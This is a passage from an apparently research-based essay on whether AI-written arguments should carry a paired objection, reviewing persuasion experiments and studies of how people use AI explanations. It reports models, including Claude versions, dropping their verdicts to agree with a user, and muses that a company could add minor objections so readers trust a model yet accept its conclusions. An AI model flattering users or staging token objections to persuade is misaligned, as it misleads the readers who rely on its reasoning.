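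A third failure is raising stock objections. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares human and model-written essays on public debates and argues that models make the debate less varied. On crowding in US national parks, for example, one human writer proposed raising entrance fees and spending the money on overdue maintenance, while the models suggested restricting access and requiring reservations. If a model raises the same few objections to every argument in ethics, readers will soon learn to ignore them.

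Asking a model for more candidate objections may not help much. In a creative-writing test by Bamberger and colleagues, a model at its least random setting answered the same prompt eight times and produced only 1.7 meaningfully different responses on average. When they chose a different template for each attempt, such as a particular personality or audience, and made the model start from it, the number rose to 4.2, compared with 3.0 for the best alternative method. Quality also improved. A template for objections might specify which premise to attack and whether to use a counterexample, but the creative-writing result does not show that the extra variety would include better objections.

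### Agreement with the user

A model may also criticize an argument less because the user likes it. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a legal case and then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw only the case and the opposing argument, and in 55% when it also saw its earlier verdict and the argument came as the user's reply. All four versions of Claude showed this pattern, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to training for helpfulness. GPT-5.1 instead became less likely to change its verdict.

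They argue that the problem largely disappears when a model is given arguments from two opposing advocates, because there is no single user's opinion to agree with. By the same reasoning, a system could write its objections in a separate conversation that contains the argument but not the user's opinion of it.

### Blind spots shared by author and objector

If the same model writes the argument and the objection, it may overlook the same mistake twice. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own answer than when it appears in the user's message. The error was identical in both cases, so a model that corrected it only in the user's message evidently had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

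blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Tsui tested 14 openly available models, mostly on mathematics problems, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 28% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was similar for logic and object-tracking tasks.

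Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on about 5,300 examples of error correction reduced it by 76%. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Training data for reasoning models contains far more examples of self-correction, so their blind spot may be smaller.

Tsui inserted the errors in these tests. Of the mistakes that models made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when shown the same mistakes as someone else's. A system should still present its argument to the objector as another author's work, since this takes almost no effort, but most of the mistakes the objector would otherwise have missed may remain.

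A second model might catch some of them if it makes different mistakes, but the evidence so far gives some reason to doubt that it does. The judges in Suttle and Lillis' study came from several companies, yet they agreed in rating GPT-4o's arguments poorly, which neither law graduate did. Drucker and Mahowald's model judge was also more lenient than the human experts. Companies also train their models on much of the same text, so a philosophical mistake that is common in that text could get past both the model that writes the argument and the model that objects to it.

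## Persuasion experiments with one-sided and two-sided messages

Showing readers a good objection may change how much they agree with the argument. Psychologists have studied such effects since the Second World War because propagandists and advertisers face a similar choice. They can send a one-sided message or a two-sided one, which either refutes the opposing arguments or leaves them unanswered.

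### The wartime experiment

In early 1945, the US Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic about an early end to the war. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists working for the War Department, used this problem to test whether a persuader should mention opposing arguments. They published the study in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), and Schramm (1960) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

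Two radio programmes argued that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme lasted about 15 minutes and gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army. The two-sided programme contained the same material plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval victories and Japan's shipping losses, but still concluded that the war would be long.

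Eight platoons heard each programme, and eight more heard neither. The analysis covered 625 men who had given their opinions a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. For each group, Hovland and colleagues took the percentage of men whose estimate of the war's length had risen by at least half a year and subtracted the percentage whose estimate had fallen by at least that much. They then subtracted the result for the men who heard neither programme from the result for each of the other two groups.

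Overall, the two programmes were almost equally effective, but the results differed according to what the men had expected beforehand and whether they had graduated from high school:

| Expected length of war | High school | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | All men | 36% | 48% |
| Under two years | Not graduated | 44% | 51% |
| Under two years | Graduated | 30% | 44% |
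| Two years or more | All men | 52% | 23% |
| Two years or more | Not graduated | 64% | −3% |
| Two years or more | Graduated | 39% | 54% |

Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, draws the usual conclusion that a two-sided message works better on educated people, and a one-sided message works best on less educated people who already agree. The claim about less educated people depends on a single row of the table. Only about one man in four already expected a long war, and about half of those had not finished high school, so probably fewer than 30 such men heard each programme. Hovland and colleagues calculated that so large a difference would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But they assigned whole platoons to each programme, and men in the same platoon influence one another, so the result is less certain than they calculated.

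Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. Moscow had announced less than a week earlier that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan, so many soldiers were aware of the possibility. The omission hurt the two-sided programme more. When asked what important facts were missing, 23% of its listeners wrote in Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Soviet help, 28% of those who heard the two-sided programme thought it had covered all the important facts, compared with 46% of those who heard the one-sided programme. The two-sided programme was still more persuasive for these men, but only by 7 points, compared with 16 points among men who also expected a short war but were not counting on the Soviet Union.

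Attaching an objection to an argument also suggests that the system has considered the other side. Readers who know a better objection than the one shown may therefore trust the system less than if it had shown none. The safeguard is mainly meant to help readers who don't know a better objection, and they can't notice that one is missing.

Japan announced its surrender in August 1945, three months after V-E Day and days after the Soviet Union had entered the war against it. The men who had expected a short war were right. By mentioning some opposing arguments, the two-sided programme convinced more of them of the false conclusion than the one-sided programme did. This was not deliberate deception, because most military experts had believed that conclusion. As Hovland and colleagues point out, the two-sided programme did not try to give the best case for a short war, so its listeners never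 heard the strongest objection.

### Resistance to later arguments

Lumsdaine and Irving Janis (1953) asked what happens when people hear the other side later. Their participants heard a one-sided or a two-sided message arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for years. A week later, half of them heard a message arguing the opposite view before giving their opinions again.

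Among participants who heard no opposing message, the two versions did about equally well. A net 64% moved towards the conclusion after the one-sided version and 69% after the two-sided version. Among those who heard an opposing message, the net figure fell to 2% for the one-sided version but only to 61% for the two-sided version.

Cohen notes that the opposing message added some new material but mostly elaborated on arguments that the two-sided version had already mentioned. The experiment therefore shows mainly that people resist arguments they have met before. Cohen also reports an alternative explanation from the psychologist Leon Festinger. The two-sided version may have made the topic seem controversial and started discussions during the week, and these discussions may have fixed people's opinions.

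The audience's familiarity with the opposing arguments also seems to affect whether a message persuades in the first place. Cohen describes a 1955 study by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky in which facts for the other side reduced persuasion when the audience had not already known them. Leaving out well-known facts also weakened the message. A persuader would therefore do best to mention only the objections that the audience already knows. A paired objection, however, is most useful when it tells readers something they would not have thought of.

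### Answered and unanswered objections

Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, combined the results of many experiments to test two explanations. The first came from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory about when people examine arguments closely and when they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Allen took the model to predict that the more persuasive type of message would depend on whether the audience was already favourable. The second was the discounting hypothesis, that listeners discount a one-sided message because they suspect the speaker of leaving something out. It predicts that two-sided messages will persuade more.

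The audience's initial view did not have the predicted effect. Two-sided messages persuaded more than one-sided messages when they refuted the opposing arguments, and less when they did not. Allen considers this consistent with the discounting hypothesis, but that hypothesis alone does not explain why unanswered objections reduce agreement. Presumably an unanswered objection also gives people a reason to disagree, which outweighs any gain in trust.

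A result like this could depend on the particular messages used, because an experiment with a single topic can't separate the effect of refutation in general from the effect of one especially good reply. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, therefore compared all three types of message using 17 different messages. They found the same order as an earlier meta-analysis, and the effects were consistent across the messages.

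Daniel O'Keefe's larger meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), covered 107 studies and measured effects as correlations between the type of message and how far people were persuaded. Compared with one-sided messages, two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive on average when they refuted the opposing arguments (a correlation of about 0.08 across 42 studies) and slightly less persuasive when they didn't (about −0.05 across 65 studies). If half of all participants were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the two-sided message persuaded 54% and the one-sided message 46%. With a correlation of −0.05, the figures would be 47.5% and 52.5%.

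Messages with refutation also seemed more credible. Neither the audience's initial opinion nor its education reliably changed which type of message persuaded more, so the best-known findings of the wartime experiment do not hold in general.

Consumer advertising is an exception. When an advertisement admits a weakness in the product without rebutting it, people find the advertisement more credible and are about as likely to be persuaded as they are by a one-sided advertisement. This is plausibly because people expect advertisers to hide their products' faults, so an admission is a pleasant surprise. Advertisers can also choose to admit something trivial. An AI company could gain in the same way by attaching minor objections to its model's arguments, because readers might trust the model more and still accept all its conclusions.

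These averages suggest that, compared with never seeing the objection, readers are slightly less likely to agree with an argument when a paired objection goes unanswered and slightly more likely to agree when the argument's author replies to it. A developer who adds a reply for the sake of fairness could therefore make the system more persuasive. The effect of an unanswered objection might be larger than the studies show, because a paired objection is meant to be the strongest one, and persuaders have little reason to include the strongest objection to their own case.

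### How dependable the pattern is

Even a well-established average may poorly predict the next message's effect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to use humour, tell a story or present both sides. The typical choice made only a small difference, with a median correlation of about 0.10. The messages themselves may still have been persuasive, since two very persuasive messages can differ little in their effect.

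They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect should fall in 95% of similar future studies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better on average could easily be worse in the next study.

The average for two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones was −0.002, the closest to zero of all 30, with a prediction interval from −0.277 to 0.273. In the terms used above, the next study could find the two-sided message anywhere from 28 percentage points behind to 27 ahead. This average combines messages with and without refutation, whose effects roughly cancel out. It is also based on the same 107 studies as O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, so it adds no new evidence.

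Results remained hard to predict even when studies were grouped by a shared condition, such as leaving the opposing arguments unanswered. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 further averages for such groups, and in 90 of them the prediction interval still included both positive and negative values. The same was true of 211 of the 214 averages for studies that shared two conditions.

The 17-message experiment found more consistent results than the review did, but one team ran it and used the same design for every message, whereas the studies in the review differed in topic, audience and method. Chatbot users ask about many topics, so the review is probably the better guide to how they would respond. A developer can't assume that an unanswered objection will lower agreement with a given argument, or that answering the objection will raise it.

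The amount of evidence was one of the two choices that had a dependable effect. Messages with more evidence were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.225 and a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that much of AI systems' persuasive advantage comes from the number of factual claims they make. It also suggests that a short objection may do little to offset a long argument full of evidence, whether or not the argument's author replies to it.

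### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that hearing a weakened argument against a belief could prepare people to resist a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body by exposing it to a weakened virus. He studied "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people have hardly ever heard anyone dispute them, such as the belief that everyone should have a medical check-up every year.

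In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave students one of two defences of a truism. A supportive defence offered reasons for believing it, while a refutational defence mentioned some arguments against it and then refuted them. In a later session, the students read an attack on the truism and rated how far they agreed with it on a 15-point scale:

- With no defence and no attack, the average was 12.6.
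- With an attack but no defence, it was 6.6.
- With a supportive defence before the attack, it was 7.4.
- With a refutational defence before the attack, it was 10.3.

The students who had read only reasons in favour gave up the belief almost as readily as those with no defence. In a second experiment by the same two psychologists, refuting one set of arguments protected a truism against different arguments nearly as well as against the same ones, so the students had gained more than a few prepared answers.

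McGuire (1961) suggests that people pay little attention to reasons for a belief that already seems obvious. On this account, reading an argument against the belief shocks them into realising that it is open to attack, and they take more interest in defending it. He therefore predicted that a supportive defence would be ineffective alone but would help when combined with a refutational one.

### When an AI system answers its own objections

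Pairing an argument with a weak objection could do harm. If a system raises a weak objection to its argument and then answers it, the reader may agree with the argument more and may also become harder to persuade with a better objection later. This is an inference from experiments by McGuire and by Lumsdaine and Janis, which did not compare weak objections with strong ones or study AI.

This might happen with the argument about moral knowledge. The system might raise the weak objection about people who deny that the Earth is round against premise 2, and reply that they don't count as thoughtful. The reply is reasonable, and the reader comes away believing that the premise has survived a challenge. If a friend raises the better objection a week later, that premise 2 fails its own test, the reader may treat it as another objection of a kind already answered.

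The effect may be smaller in practice. McGuire's students had believed the truisms for most of their lives, whereas someone who has just read a philosophical argument may have little attachment to its conclusion. Lumsdaine and Janis found resistance in people who had only recently adopted a view, but the later message mostly used arguments those people had already heard. Philosophical claims are also seldom truisms, and someone who already knows that philosophers disagree about moral knowledge will not be shocked to find an objection.

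If the effect occurs, it harms readers only when they ought to change their minds. A reader who has accepted a sound argument benefits from being able to resist bad objections to it. But McGuire's procedure doesn't require the defended belief to be true, and a system that can refute weak objections to sound arguments can usually do the same for unsound ones.

A developer could reduce the risk by leaving the objection unanswered, which would also remove the average gain in persuasion. But readers would then never see good replies to bad objections. The developer could instead allow a reply only when an independent ranking has put the objection first, so that the argument's author can't choose a weak one.

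### Messages written by language models

Recent experiments on persuasion by language models have mostly varied factors other than whether a message addresses the opposing side. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Argyle and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on four AI-generated strategies for persuading people who disagreed, testing whether it helps to tailor a message to the reader's traits and beliefs, or to use interaction to make the reader think harder about the argument. Neither comparison isolates the effect of answering an objection.

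Conversations between people and AI systems may already include a good deal of refutation, because people can raise their own objections to a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, and the chatbot can answer each one. Such a conversation resembles a two-sided message with refutation, except that the listener chooses the objections. This may partly explain why the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were so persuasive, but their comparison with human debaters can't show it, because the debaters could answer objections too.

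Knowing that an AI system wrote an objection may also affect how people receive it. Stanford (2025) describes experiments in which people read policy arguments against their own beliefs. Supporters of vaccination, for example, read a case against it. The text was the same, but the researchers told some participants that people had written it and others that AI had. Participants who believed the author was AI were more receptive to the arguments and more willing to share them and look for more information.

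This is encouraging for paired objections, because readers who like an argument's conclusion are the most likely to dismiss an objection to it. But AI also generates the argument, so readers who dislike the conclusion may become more receptive to the argument. The experiments measured openness to opposing views, and people who become more open to a good case against their beliefs may become just as open to a bad one.

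### Agreement with sound and unsound arguments

Most of this research was meant to help persuaders, so it measures how many people agree with the message after reading or hearing it. A paired objection is meant to help readers agree with sound arguments and reject unsound ones. An average change in agreement can't show whether the objection helps them do that.

Take again the reader who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, which gives a discrimination of 20 points. Suppose that unanswered objections lower this reader's agreement by an average of 5 points, with equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments. Several things could have happened:

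- Both figures fell by 5 points, to 75% and 55%. Discrimination is still 20 points.
- Agreement with sound arguments fell by 1 point and with unsound ones by 9, to 79% and 51%. Discrimination rose to 28 points.
- Agreement with sound arguments fell by 9 points and with unsound ones by 1, to 71% and 59%. Discrimination fell to 12 points.

A persuasion experiment would produce the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to use both sound and unsound arguments, and present each one with no objection, with an unanswered objection, and with an answered objection.

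The closest research in this literature is on argument strength. According to O'Keefe and Hoeken, strong arguments persuade more than weak ones, with an average correlation of 0.19 over 13 studies. That is more than twice the average effect of refuting the other side. It doesn't establish that people respond to the quality of reasoning, because researchers usually decide which arguments are strong by asking a separate group how convincing they find them. By that measure, an unsound argument counts as strong if it convinces enough people.

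## Experiments in which one person sees both sides from an AI

Experiments with AI advice, unlike most persuasion experiments, use questions with known answers, so they can show whether people agree with the AI when they should. They can measure how much accuracy people gain from seeing the other side when the AI is wrong (G in the break-even formula) and how much they lose when it is right (L).

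### Both sides of a factual claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Eighty people judged whether claims were true or false. The claims were difficult, because the people who wrote them had used Wikipedia to make up statements that would fool others. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help:

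- no help at all
- the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia
- a single explanation, which gave the model's verdict on the claim and the reasons for it
- both sides, with one explanation of why the claim was true next to another of why it was false
- the Wikipedia paragraphs together with the single explanation

Sixteen people received each kind of help. The model based all its explanations on the same ten paragraphs. Its single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

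The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly when the single explanation was right and when it was wrong. Discrimination is calculated from these figures, counting the single explanation's answer as the advice even for groups that did not see that explanation.

| Help | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
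| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Seeing both sides instead raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right. G is therefore 21 points and L is 14, so the break-even point is 21/35, or 60%. The explanations were right 78% of the time, so showing both sides should reduce overall accuracy by about 6 points.

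Participants nevertheless became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination rising by 7 points. They also became more doubtful, and because most of the explanations were correct, the extra doubt did more harm than good. Showing both sides would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were at least 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

These estimates are rough because participants varied a lot and each group had only 16 people. A 7-point rise in discrimination could easily be due to chance, and the break-even point could just as easily be 50% or 70%.

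Showing people the Wikipedia paragraphs worked about as well as showing them explanations for both sides, and the difference was not significant. For factual claims, a developer could therefore show people the sources instead of the opposing explanation. This option is seldom available in philosophy, because no encyclopedia paragraph settles questions such as whether disagreement rules out moral knowledge.

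### How readers chose between the sides

Si and colleagues also asked participants to explain their decisions. When people saw both sides, they most often based their decisions on which explanation was stronger (41.8% of cases). One participant wrote that the supporting explanation seemed to be trying too hard.

In another 26.9% of cases, the two explanations gave the same answer, and people adopted it. One false claim concerned the price paid for the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*. The explanation meant to support the claim called it true but included the fact that there had been more than one sled. Sometimes the model even called a claim true when it had been instructed to argue that the claim was false.

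In these cases, the model's failure to make a good case for an answer was good evidence that the answer was false. But this depends on the model being bad at defending falsehoods. GPT-4.5, the model in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, persuaded people at least as often with false answers as with true ones, although it had trouble keeping some false positions coherent. If newer models' arguments for false answers have fewer noticeable flaws, readers may gain less from seeing both sides than they did with GPT-3.5.

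Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes were easy to see. A reader needs no knowledge of astronomy to reject its argument against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It wrote that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim.

Participants could not detect other mistakes from the explanations alone. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting explanation repeated this, while the opposing one put him fifth, and the wrong explanation misled some participants. The pair does show exactly which fact is in dispute, so someone with a search engine could check it quickly.

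Philosophical objections can resemble either example. A reader can tell that an objection misquotes a premise by checking the argument. But if the argument and the objection rest on conflicting principles about knowledge, the reader learns what the disagreement is and has nowhere to look up the answer.

People who answered correctly after seeing only a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For one true claim, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, the explanation's verdict was "false", but its reasons confirmed both facts. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, so readers would have fewer clues and would need an objection more.

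### Differences from a paired objection

The two-sided display differed from a paired objection in two ways. First, it did not show which answer the model would have given. Participants who would have copied that answer had to decide for themselves, and this alone could have reduced over-reliance.

The table gives some support to this explanation. The two groups that saw the model's verdict were 87% accurate when it was right and 35% or 43% accurate when it was wrong. On the same claims, the group that saw only the paragraphs was 79% and 54% accurate, and the group that saw both sides was 73% and 56% accurate. Removing the verdict may therefore explain most of the difference. If so, adding an objection while keeping the verdict might bring much less benefit, and also less harm.

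Second, the opposing explanation argued for the opposite answer and did not attack the other explanation's argument. Like an objection to a conclusion, it did not have to identify the mistake. The experiment also scored only the final answer, so it can't show whether anyone understood what was wrong with a bad explanation.

To separate these effects, researchers could compare four groups, each shown an argument with or without a verdict and with or without an objection to a premise. Suh and colleagues expect that people who have to deal with the gaps in an AI system's explanation will rely on the system for better reasons, but they did not test this.

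*Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles that people give language models in decision-making, suggests that users' accuracy may also depend on whether the counterarguments are accurate and reasonable.

### Dissent from a second model

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, kept the AI's verdict on the screen. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or the work of writers who knew only the hotel's name and website. A simple text classifier gave a prediction for each review and was wrong about 8 of them. Participants saw one of four displays:

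- the prediction alone
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted
- the same display, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction, with the words for and against it highlighted, all according to the first model

Adding the second model's dissent significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the first model's supporting words, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Over-reliance was also lower than when the first model supplied the words on both sides, so the benefit did not come merely from having more to read. This is some evidence for taking objections from a second model. But people also saw the second model's opposite prediction, which may have influenced them more than its highlighted words did.

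Those words were hardly an argument, either. A few participants reported following whichever prediction had more highlighting. A reader of philosophical arguments could make a similar mistake by siding with the longer text.

Overall accuracy can stay the same even if participants reject more of the correct predictions. For example, if dissent lowered agreement with wrong predictions by 15 points, participants would make 1.2 more correct judgements across the 8 reviews the AI got wrong. For overall accuracy to stay exactly the same, they would have to make 1.2 fewer correct judgements on the other 12 reviews, a 10-point rise in under-reliance. In general, if a display leaves accuracy unchanged in an experiment, its break-even point is the AI's accuracy in that experiment, here 60%. The classifier was right about 87% of reviews overall, so dissent would lower people's accuracy if it accompanied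 every prediction and they reacted in the same way.

Real dissent would be much rarer, however. The two models disagreed about only 32 reviews, or 10% of the test set, and Reingold and colleagues chose all 20 of their reviews from these. The first model was wrong about roughly 12% of the whole test set but at least 25% of the reviews on which the second model disagreed. If a second model objects only when it really disagrees, an objection is therefore a sign that the first model is more likely to be wrong.

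Participants could not benefit from this, because every review they saw came with dissent. Reingold and colleagues also describe ways to produce dissent on demand. One is to retrain a model on a single review until its prediction flips, which worked for about 80% of the test set. The existence of such dissent is almost no evidence of whether the original prediction was right, and the same is true of an objection from a model told to object.

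A system for philosophy could ask a second model whether it accepts an argument before asking it for objections, and show the reader its answer. This would preserve some of the information in real disagreement, as long as the two models do not miss the same problems.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with the reader's

The other side can also be the answer the reader would probably have given. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. For example, the AI recommended Pilates for Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

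An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates. The contrastive explanation starts with the point that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, and then gives flexibility as the advantage of Pilates. A separate model trained on earlier human decisions predicts what people would choose.

People who had seen these explanations became better at choosing exercises without the AI than people who had seen ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. They also seemed to learn more than people who saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise, but the difference was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning.

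This is encouraging for philosophy, where readers may want to improve their own judgement as well as reach the right answer. But the contrastive explanation always ends by defending the AI's choice, so the experiment does not show what happens when an objection goes unanswered. The format is also close to a two-sided message with refutation, which on average makes people slightly more likely to agree, so a system could use it to make a bad recommendation more convincing.

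Contrastive explanations address what the reader is probably already thinking, but a paired objection helps most when the reader would not have thought of it, so the two approaches also conflict over which objection to show. For the argument about moral knowledge, many readers may already be thinking that some moral views are obviously true, but fewer will notice that premise 2 undermines itself.

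An experiment by Ma and colleagues came closer to testing an objection. According to *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it compared direct recommendations with two other designs. One presented the evidence for and against each possible answer, and the other highlighted the evidence against the user's preferred answer. Each design had advantages and drawbacks. The task was to classify simple texts, and the challenge was to the user's answer, not to an argument from the AI.

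### Explanations that nothing opposes

Several newer experiments provide a baseline by measuring how people respond when an AI system makes its case with no objection presented.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o gave them either a prediction alone or a prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People were about equally accurate in all four cases. Explanations made them follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

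Exploratory analyses suggest that the more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Learning the correct answer after every case was not enough to protect participants. Still, they were predicting uncertain outcomes from a few facts about a person, and even well-reasoned predictions of this kind are often wrong.

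Jones and colleagues found a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In their first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answers rose from 21% before the final conversation with the AI adviser to 76% afterwards, while their accuracy was 51% before and 47% after. Jones and colleagues did not show participants an objection, which might have reduced this overconfidence.

In one comparison, conversations with a chatbot persuaded people far more than a static hint, a message that only stated an answer. A paired objection is also a fixed text, so it may be too weak to offset an argument that a chatbot has defended over several messages. The comparison is imperfect because an objection gives reasons and the hint gave none.

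The information a system leaves out may matter as much as the information it shows. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave people predictions about strangers' incomes and about whether defendants would reoffend. GPT-4 had written a short analysis of how each fact about the person might support the prediction. Showing people all the analyses, at once or one after another, did not significantly improve their accuracy.

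Li and colleagues then used data on how people had reacted to such analyses to build a system that chose which ones to show. The system showed fewer analyses, and people were more accurate and less over-reliant than with simpler ways of presenting them. This suggests that showing objections selectively may work better than attaching one to every argument. But choosing well requires some idea of which answer is right. Developers can test that idea against past cases when the question is about income or reoffending, but they have no comparable records for moral philosophy.

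*Show me the evidence* comes closer to testing an objection. Its 208 participants saw eight fact-checking claims, each with an AI verdict, and half of the verdicts were right. Participants could accept the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed passages for and against the verdict. A third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

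| Explanation | Correct verdicts accepted | Incorrect verdicts accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Explaining the uncertainty may have made people slightly more cautious about all verdicts, but there is no good evidence that it helped them tell right from wrong. Those explanations also mixed points for and against the verdict, and some participants found them contradictory or confusing. A single clear objection might work better. (The same experiment is a chapter in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which is therefore not independent evidence.)

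The option to ask for more research makes this experiment a better model for philosophy than one that forces people to answer "true" or "false". A reader who meets a good objection can suspend judgement, and often should, but an experiment that counts only "true" or "false" answers can't distinguish that reader from someone who is guessing.

### Whether readers open optional material

A designer could save space by putting the objection behind a button. No experiment discussed here measured how often people would press it, but some have measured how often people open other optional material.

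In *Show me the evidence*, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three people never opened any. Earlier studies offered links to outside websites, and people clicked only about 10% to 28% of the time. The documents in *Show me the evidence* were easier to reach because they opened inside the task. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and knew that their job was to evaluate the AI, which gave them more reason to look than someone asking a chatbot a passing question.

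Explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. An AI's argument may satisfy readers in the same way, so that they don't open the objection paired with it. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less (a modest correlation of −0.29). The readers most likely to accept a bad argument may therefore be the least likely to open an objection to it.

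Material can affect readers who don't open it. In one earlier study that the paper describes, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources, although they clicked a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that those sources were good, and people may have responded to their reputation. Readers have no such reputation to go on with an unopened objection, and a button labelled "strongest objection" might only reassure them that the system had considered the other side.

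These results favour showing the objection in full, next to the argument. People may still not read it, and none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether they learn to skip text that appears every time.

### Time, confidence and effort

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took about 1 minute per claim with the single explanation, 2.5 minutes with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 2.7 minutes with both. The single explanation was popular for a good reason, since it produced about the same overall accuracy as the paragraphs in less than half the time. But people spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

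Among people who saw both sides, the time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (−0.01). Reading for longer evidently did not help them choose between the two explanations, perhaps because both often lacked the information they needed, as in the case of Joe Torre.

Ideally, an objection would make people less confident only when they are wrong. People who saw one or both explanations were less confident than people who saw the paragraphs, both when they were right and when they were wrong. They were still too sure of their mistakes. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the second model's dissent trusted the AI's predictions least. The AI misjudged 8 of the 20 reviews they saw, so some loss of trust was appropriate. With a more accurate AI, the same loss could lead people to reject good advice.

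Effort also affects whether people will accept a safeguard. Reicherts and colleagues had 21 people make investment decisions with two kinds of AI assistant. One recommended funds to buy. The other asked users to write down their reasoning, then added comments pointing out possible gaps. The comments led to slightly better decisions and fitted more naturally into people's thinking, but the recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred.

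People can also dislike seeing the other side because of when it appears. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version in which people chose an exercise first and then saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own. They learned about as much and were about as accurate as people who saw the contrast before deciding, but they felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI. Earlier research that the paper cites found that making people decide before they see AI advice reduces over-reliance, but that people dislike it.

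A paired objection is aimed at the AI's argument rather than the reader's choice, so it may annoy readers less. It would still give them more to read and often leave them less certain. Those who dislike this can switch to a chatbot that gives only the argument.

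## Experiments with devil's advocates in groups

A group can argue about a paired objection, unlike someone who reads it alone. But groups also tend to agree too early because members want to fit in, a problem psychologists call groupthink. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred option whether or not they believe their own arguments.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

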